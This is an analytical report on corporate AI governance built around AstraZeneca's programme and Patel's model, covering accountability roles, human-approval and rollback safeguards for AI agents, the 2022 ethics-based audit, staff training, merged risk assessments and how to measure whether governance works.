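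Experience with AI doesn't remove the risk of using it. In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several severe outages in one week, including a six-hour outage that blocked checkout, account access and pricing for millions of customers. A Wharton School digest calls Amazon one of the world's most advanced adopters of generative AI and presents the outages as a lesson in governing AI agents. The outages don't refute Patel's claim, which is only that not using AI *can* be the greater risk. But that claim is too weak to justify approving a particular use until someone has compared the risk of using AI there with the risk of not using it.

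### Who answers for a decision

A company that asks all its staff to make good decisions about AI may end up with nobody accountable for them. Bristows warns that governance can fail where responsibility is too diffuse, and says that someone needs to own the process. It suggests that in many organisations, clearly allocating roles may work better than having one central team approve every use. The table applies the roles Bristows lists to the hypothetical company's CV-screening tool. The owners shown are invented for this report.

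| Role | Possible owner |
|---|---|
| Identifies the AI use | The recruitment manager who wants the tool |
| Approves it | The AI committee, because the use is high-risk |
| Monitors it | A recruitment analyst |
| Reviews the supplier's terms | A procurement lawyer |
| Manages incidents | The head of recruitment operations |
| Keeps the governance framework up to date | The head of AI governance |

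Even a complete table doesn't settle who owns the risk when an AI-supported decision is wrong or biased, a question that Lee's firm, Simmons & Simmons, raises in *Responsible and ethical AI governance* (2026). For this tool, the owner should probably be the executive in charge of recruitment, because the head of AI governance can answer for the quality of the review but isn't responsible for hiring.

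The objection about accountability therefore applies to a company that trains its staff and does nothing more, but not to one that spreads decisions widely and gives each use of AI a named owner.

Naming an owner is harder for tools that staff build themselves. Suppose an analyst makes an assistant for her own use, 400 colleagues start relying on it, and then she leaves. She never agreed to maintain it for them, and her manager may not know it exists. A company could require a new review and a permanent owner once a tool passes a certain number of users, and switch off any tool that has no owner.

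Patel recommends an operating model, senior sponsors and good relations with technical teams. He doesn't specify in his slides, his 2024 predictions or the AI Unscripted interview who should sit on a committee, who chairs it, who can overrule it or who signs off a high-risk use. He is clearly aware of the problem, at least for AI agents. The programme of a June 2026 summit on responsible AI lists him for a session on defining responsibility for agents, and the session description names unclear accountability as one of the challenges.

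### AI agents

Patel explains in his slides that with earlier kinds of AI, a person received a prediction or a piece of content and decided what to do with it. An agent's output is an action, such as a payment or a change to a record. Lee describes a shift from asking whether people can trust an output to asking what actions a system can initiate, and under what constraints.

Patel says bluntly that agents exist mainly to remove people from the loop. Yet his slides also list human approval among five safeguards for agents. They name the safeguards without explaining them, but in general such controls work as follows:

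- **Oversight and approval gates.** The agent stops at set points and waits for a person to agree.
- **Bounded autonomy.** Developers restrict which actions the agent may take and how far it may go, for example with a spending cap.
- **Restrictions on tools and data.** The agent can reach only the software and files that its task requires.
- **Logging and traceability.** The system records what the agent read and did, so that people can reconstruct a mistake.
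- **Interruption and rollback.** People can stop the agent and reverse its actions where possible.

An example from Patel's 2024 predictions combines several of these. A travel company uses an agent to book trips. Patel suggests the company might require the customer's approval before any booking, have the agent always offer several options, or bar it from booking trips that cost too much or have inflexible cancellation terms. The agent should not share one customer's itinerary with another. The cancellation rule is easy to overlook, but it makes rollback possible, because the customer can still cancel if the agent books the wrong flight.

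Patel's two positions are compatible in this case. The agent searches, compares and fills in forms on its own, and the customer makes one decision before any money changes hands. The positions would conflict if the company demanded approval for every step, because the agent would save hardly any time. Patel's slides also cite *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of 306 technical and business leaders by Melissa Pan and colleagues. It found that agents in use tended to have limited autonomy and that human checks on their work played a key role, though practice may have changed since.

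Approval gates work less well as the number of requests grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one employee supervises agents that ask for approval 300 times a day. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take two and a half hours, and the employee will probably stop reading the requests long before the end. This is the same problem the committee has, but for one person. London Business School reports the argument that quickly approving large volumes of automated decisions does not count as control. On this view, people should be the last layer of defence, behind limits in the model and the system, and they need enough time, information and authority to step in.

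In *Human in the Loop*, Baumann describes a framework from the research firm Gartner in which a person at first approves each significant action of a new agent. Baumann stresses that this approval step was meant to be temporary, and notes that it can turn into automation bias, a tendency to accept whatever the machine proposes.

People may also be too slow to intervene. An agent can go seriously wrong before they can arrange a meeting about it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The remedies SiliconANGLE discusses include tight permissions, reversible actions and deliberate bottlenecks that slow the agent down. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, divide human oversight of agents into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. An audit can explain a wrong payment only after the money has gone.

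A sensible company would therefore start by restricting the agent's tools, data and actions, since these restrictions take effect as fast as the agent works. It would make actions reversible where it could, and require human approval only for the few that are irreversible or seriously affect people.

Somebody has to decide which actions those are. In the Law What's Next discussion, Patel asked which domains should remain fundamentally human, however capable agents become, because they call for ethical, moral, strategic or financial judgement. The hosts' summary doesn't include a list from him. A company should leave this question to a committee rather than to the employee building an agent, who wants to save time and so has an interest in the answer. Even a large company may have only a few dozen of these decisions to make in a year, such as whether an agent may reject a job applicant or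 pay a supplier, and a committee that can hear 32 cases a month has time for them.

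## What the AstraZeneca experience shows

AstraZeneca's AI governance programme began before Patel joined at the beginning of 2023. The company had already published ethics principles, created a board to review high-risk uses and paid an outside firm to audit the arrangement. Two papers from 2022 describe that early work in far more detail than interviews and talks describe the years since. The papers predate ChatGPT and cover an earlier period, but they show which parts of Patel's model the company had tried before he arrived.

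### The programme Patel inherited

AstraZeneca almost certainly published its AI ethics principles in November 2020, not in 2021 as Patel told AI Unscripted. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, both then at the Oxford Internet Institute, give the 2020 date in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), and their research followed the company from the principles' publication onwards.

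The principles commit AstraZeneca to using data and AI in ways that are private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. The research firm Gartner says on a marketing page, *Driving Growth Through Innovation*, that it helped formulate them. Under accountability, the company promises to govern each system in proportion to its impact and risk. AstraZeneca therefore had a policy of proportionate review, Patel's first tip for other companies, two years before he arrived.

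Each business area could design its own AI governance as long as it followed the principles. To help, the company wrote a compliance document that turned each principle into more concrete requirements, and an online playbook on developing, testing and deploying AI. It also set up an advisory service for project teams and an "AI resolution board" for high-risk uses.

In late 2021 an outside professional services firm carried out an ethics-based audit, which compares an organisation's conduct with its stated principles. The auditors interviewed decision-makers, read sample documents and looked at selected projects in depth. They did not examine source code, data sets or model outputs. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Separately, about four full-time staff coordinated AI governance across the company during 2020 and 2021.

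Mökander and Floridi observed all this over 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, reviewed working documents and interviewed 18 people, some of them several times. Three of the problems they found bear directly on Patel's later pillars:

- **There was no complete inventory.** The auditors had to rely on the business to tell them which projects to examine, so they could easily have missed a risky system that nobody mentioned.
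- **Suppliers' data was out of reach.** When the auditors asked about one system's training data, a participant admitted to having requested access from the external partner without success.
- **Word travelled slowly.** AstraZeneca spent more than six months agreeing the principles and another year embedding them, and parts of the company still didn't know about the compliance document when the audit began.

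AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate through a studentship. The researchers acknowledge that such funding can create pressure for positive results, though they reported many unflattering ones. A more serious limit is that they studied the difficulty of running an audit and did not measure its effect on any AI system, so their work cannot show that the principles made AstraZeneca's AI fairer or safer.

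Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) draw on the same experience in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*. They recommend building on existing procedures, describing which systems need review instead of arguing over what AI is, checking risk in both development and procurement, and educating staff. Three of the five authors worked for AstraZeneca and had helped to run the programme, and the journal version is labelled "Perspective". Their advice is close to Patel's but doesn't independently confirm it, because both draw on the same company.

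### Winning over technical teams and senior leaders

In his slides, Patel condenses his practical lessons into six Ps: proportionate, pragmatic, perceptive, people first, persistent and principled. "People first" repeats his argument about change management, and "principled" means that core values underpin the work. "Pragmatic" means weighing the risks of not using AI. The Road to Accountable AI adds that a pragmatic governance lead also has to pick battles.

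Patel's advice to be "perceptive" means understanding technical teams and speaking their language, and the audit study shows why this matters. One manager objected that the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics using statistical techniques that had long been standard in the industry. The internal audit function worried instead that too narrow a definition would leave out real risks.

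AstraZeneca settled this by listing examples. Its AI governance did not cover an ordinary statistical test during data analysis, but it did cover an automated test that helped assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial, because that test affected people. The statistics might be identical, so a governance lead could concede the manager's point about technique and still insist on reviewing the second use.

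Technical staff were sometimes right to be sceptical. One participant couldn't see what the audit had to do with AI, complaining that the auditors discussed only basic assumptions and whether documents were complete. The complaint was fair, since nobody tested a model. However, another employee said the governance team had raised useful new points about a project. Developers will probably respect a review more if the reviewers can find a fault they missed.

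Mökander and Floridi found that messages about AI governance worked best when they had executive backing and related to employees' daily tasks. But some staff were still unaware of the rules a year after the board itself had published the principles, which suggests that senior support needs to be "persistent".

More recently, executives have backed training. In an interview reported in CDO Magazine's *What's Next for Healthcare AI* (2025), Brian Dummann, AstraZeneca's chief data officer, described an optional programme called "Thriving in the Age of AI", which covers regulation and the limitations of AI, including hallucination. More than 17,000 employees had earned some level of certification by November 2025, and Dummann expected more than a third of the company to be certified by the end of the year.

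A third would be about 32,000 people. Yet Estrada (2026) reports in *How AstraZeneca's 17,000 AI-certified employees are helping it reach a 'stretch goal'* that the chief financial officer, Aradhana Sarin, still put the number at more than 17,000 in April 2026. Either progress slowed sharply or Sarin used an old figure. Sarin also said that everyone above a certain grade must reach at least silver, the second level. The requirement may be new since November, or the two executives may have been describing different parts of the scheme. A mandatory level is strong evidence of senior support, but a certificate shows only that someone finished the course.

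### One assessment instead of several

In CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca's AI Strategy* (2025), Dummann describes an AI Accelerator that brings technology, legal, compliance and governance staff together to review new tools and uses quickly. Under the merged privacy, security and AI assessment, a team would answer one set of questions, and reviewers would then decide where to look further. This closely resembles Patel's pillar on streamlining digital governance.

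Dummann says processes that once took weeks or months now need to take hours or days. That is a target, and Dummann gives no figures for current review times.

A combined form saves time, but one wrong answer on it can affect every review. Suppose a team ticks "no personal data" because its files contain patient codes instead of names. A privacy or security reviewer might have noticed the mistake if there were three separate forms, but with a single form, all the reviewers may decide that no deeper review is needed. A company could guard against this by having specialists check a random sample of forms that didn't trigger a deeper review.

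AstraZeneca has also been moving rules into its software platforms. Its older governance was designed for a person entering a prompt and getting one answer, which stopped working when agents began to call other agents and access systems on people's behalf. Domino's *How AstraZeneca governs agentic AI at enterprise scale*, a software vendor's summary of a talk by Dummann, reports that the company changed its approach after an internal AI audit with "eye-opening" results, which the summary doesn't describe. AstraZeneca now has a central gateway to more than 75 approved models. About 60,000 employees use its chat tools each month, and more than ten agents are in production.

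Domino also claims that building compliance into the platform eliminated the friction of reviewing project by project, which is probably too strong. AstraZeneca's May 2026 job advert, *AI Governance & Enablement Director*, includes guiding teams through the assessment and approval of individual use cases. The director would also run the inventory of AI models, report on how governance performs and set up an operating model with clear decision rights. In August 2025, the research division advertised for its own governance lead (*Senior Director, AI Governance*), partly to centralise and simplify its practices.

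The two adverts suggest that AstraZeneca was still working on the inventory, and on coordination between business areas, more than four years after the audit, although adverts describe what a company wants and tend to list everything. In CIJ Europe's *AstraZeneca's Chief Architect on Scaling Enterprise AI*, the architect, Filin-Matthews, predicts that governance and control of agents will still fall short in five years.

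### Whether governance pays

Sarin told Estrada that AstraZeneca had about 1,000 active AI pilots and would create value by turning the best of them into everyday tools. Patel's pitch to executives is that governance helps with this as well as preventing harm. Patel supports it with three surveys:

- In a 2025 PwC survey, 58% of executives said responsible AI improves the return on their AI investments.
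- In a 2025 McKinsey survey, the top benefits of investing in AI governance were greater efficiency and lower costs, more consumer trust, and a better brand reputation.
- In DataCamp's 2026 research, organisations with mature AI literacy programmes reported a positive return on AI twice as often.

Patel's slides give no sample sizes or question wording, so the figures are hard to interpret. "Twice as often" could mean 20% versus 10% or 80% versus 40%. All three firms also have a commercial interest in the subject, since PwC and McKinsey advise companies on AI and DataCamp provides training.

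Even with perfect samples, these surveys could not show that governance caused the returns. The PwC figure is an opinion, possibly from the same executives who approved the spending, and none of them could see how their company would have done without that spending. In the DataCamp result, the returns may have led to the better training, because a company that makes money from AI can afford it. Good management could also produce both the training and the profits. If the same person rates the training and the returns, an optimist will score both highly.

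Van der Meulen and colleagues interviewed 17 leaders at a financial services firm, which they call FinCo, where governance went wrong. Employees had started experimenting with generative AI as soon as it appeared, and the firm responded with a comprehensive policy, risk ratings and a secure internal platform. Regional bodies reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals once a month, and a corporate body reviewed high-risk ones once a quarter. A year later, innovation had stopped and the policy was out of date.

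FinCo had several of Patel's pillars on paper and still failed, so having the pillars is not enough. The failure supports his emphasis on proportion and speed, because even a low-risk idea could wait a month for a meeting, long enough for an employee to give up or use a free chatbot instead. But FinCo is one company, and its leaders' accounts are also self-reports.

The most plausible saving comes from finding problems early. Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that fixing a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design. The same is probably true of some AI risks, such as a data set that the company had no right to use. But AstraZeneca has not published a comparison of its governance costs and savings.

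### What to measure

Assurance, audit and performance indicators make up the one pillar of Patel's ten that could settle such questions. Mökander and colleagues are wary of scores because ethics is hard to quantify, people game a measure once it becomes a target, and checklists can turn governance into box-ticking. They would use indicators mainly to start discussions about design. That is sensible for fairness, which has several conflicting definitions, but a board also needs to know whether its controls work. The measures below are suggestions and do not come from Patel.

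| Question | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company know what AI it has? | Share of tools found in spot checks of invoices and network traffic that were already in the inventory | Misses AI on personal phones |
| Does triage work? | Share of "low-risk" uses that an independent reviewer would rate higher | Reviewers may disagree about the rating |
| Is review fast enough? | Typical and longest waits at each risk level, plus proposals that teams abandoned | Reviewers can get faster by looking less carefully |
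| Does review change anything? | Share of assessments that led to a change, and whether a later test confirmed the improvement | Reviewers may ask for trivial changes |
| Do staff make good decisions? | Answers to realistic scenarios several months after training | People may behave differently under pressure |
| Does AI cause less harm? | Number and severity of incidents, and the time taken to notice them | Better reporting makes the numbers rise |

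The triage measure takes little work. Suppose a company has rated 1,500 uses as low-risk, and an independent reviewer checks 100 of them at random and finds three that needed a full assessment. The best estimate is that 45 of the 1,500 needed one, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 130. Even about 10 would justify changing the triage questions, because each of those uses went live without the full assessment it needed.

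A company with independent business areas can also test the programme directly. It could introduce a combined assessment in a few randomly chosen areas, then in the others six months later. If waiting times fell only in the areas using the combined assessment, and independent checks found no more mistakes there than elsewhere, the company would have much better evidence than a survey can provide.

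### Would the model work elsewhere?

Mökander and colleagues call AstraZeneca's situation highly representative of companies that have recently adopted AI principles. They also argue that drug companies are unusually well placed to lead on AI governance, because they have long handled sensitive data under strict laws and spend heavily on research. Other companies probably share AstraZeneca's problems but have fewer means of solving them.

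The table applies Patel's eight tailoring factors to AstraZeneca and to a hypothetical company with 150 employees that sells CV-screening software.

| Factor | AstraZeneca | Small software company |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Business areas that work independently | Everyone knows the founders |
| Values | Medical ethics and patient safety | Fair treatment of job applicants |
| Jurisdictions | More than 100 countries | A few European countries |
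| Industry | Pharmaceuticals, with long-established controls | Software, with few inherited controls |
| Relevant laws | AI, data protection and clinical trial rules, among others | AI, data protection and employment law |
| Risk tolerance | Varies between research and patient care | Low, since one biased product could ruin the company |
| Experience with AI | Thousands of trained staff, and agents in production | Skilled developers but no governance staff |
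| Uses of AI | Many, from drug discovery to office chat | One main product and some office tools |

The eight don't include size or budget, although these may matter more than anything else for a small company. AstraZeneca had about 76,000 employees at the time of the audit, so it had one coordinator for every 19,000 employees, four in total. If one employee at the software company spent half their time on governance, that would be about 60 times as large a share of its workforce.

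The small company can do without much of AstraZeneca's structure. Its inventory would fit in a spreadsheet, the founders could make difficult decisions in an ordinary meeting, and it wouldn't need ambassadors to reach 150 people. But it is the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, and a bias in its software could affect applicants at every customer. It should spend most of its limited governance time testing that product, and pay an outsider to check the results if it can afford to.
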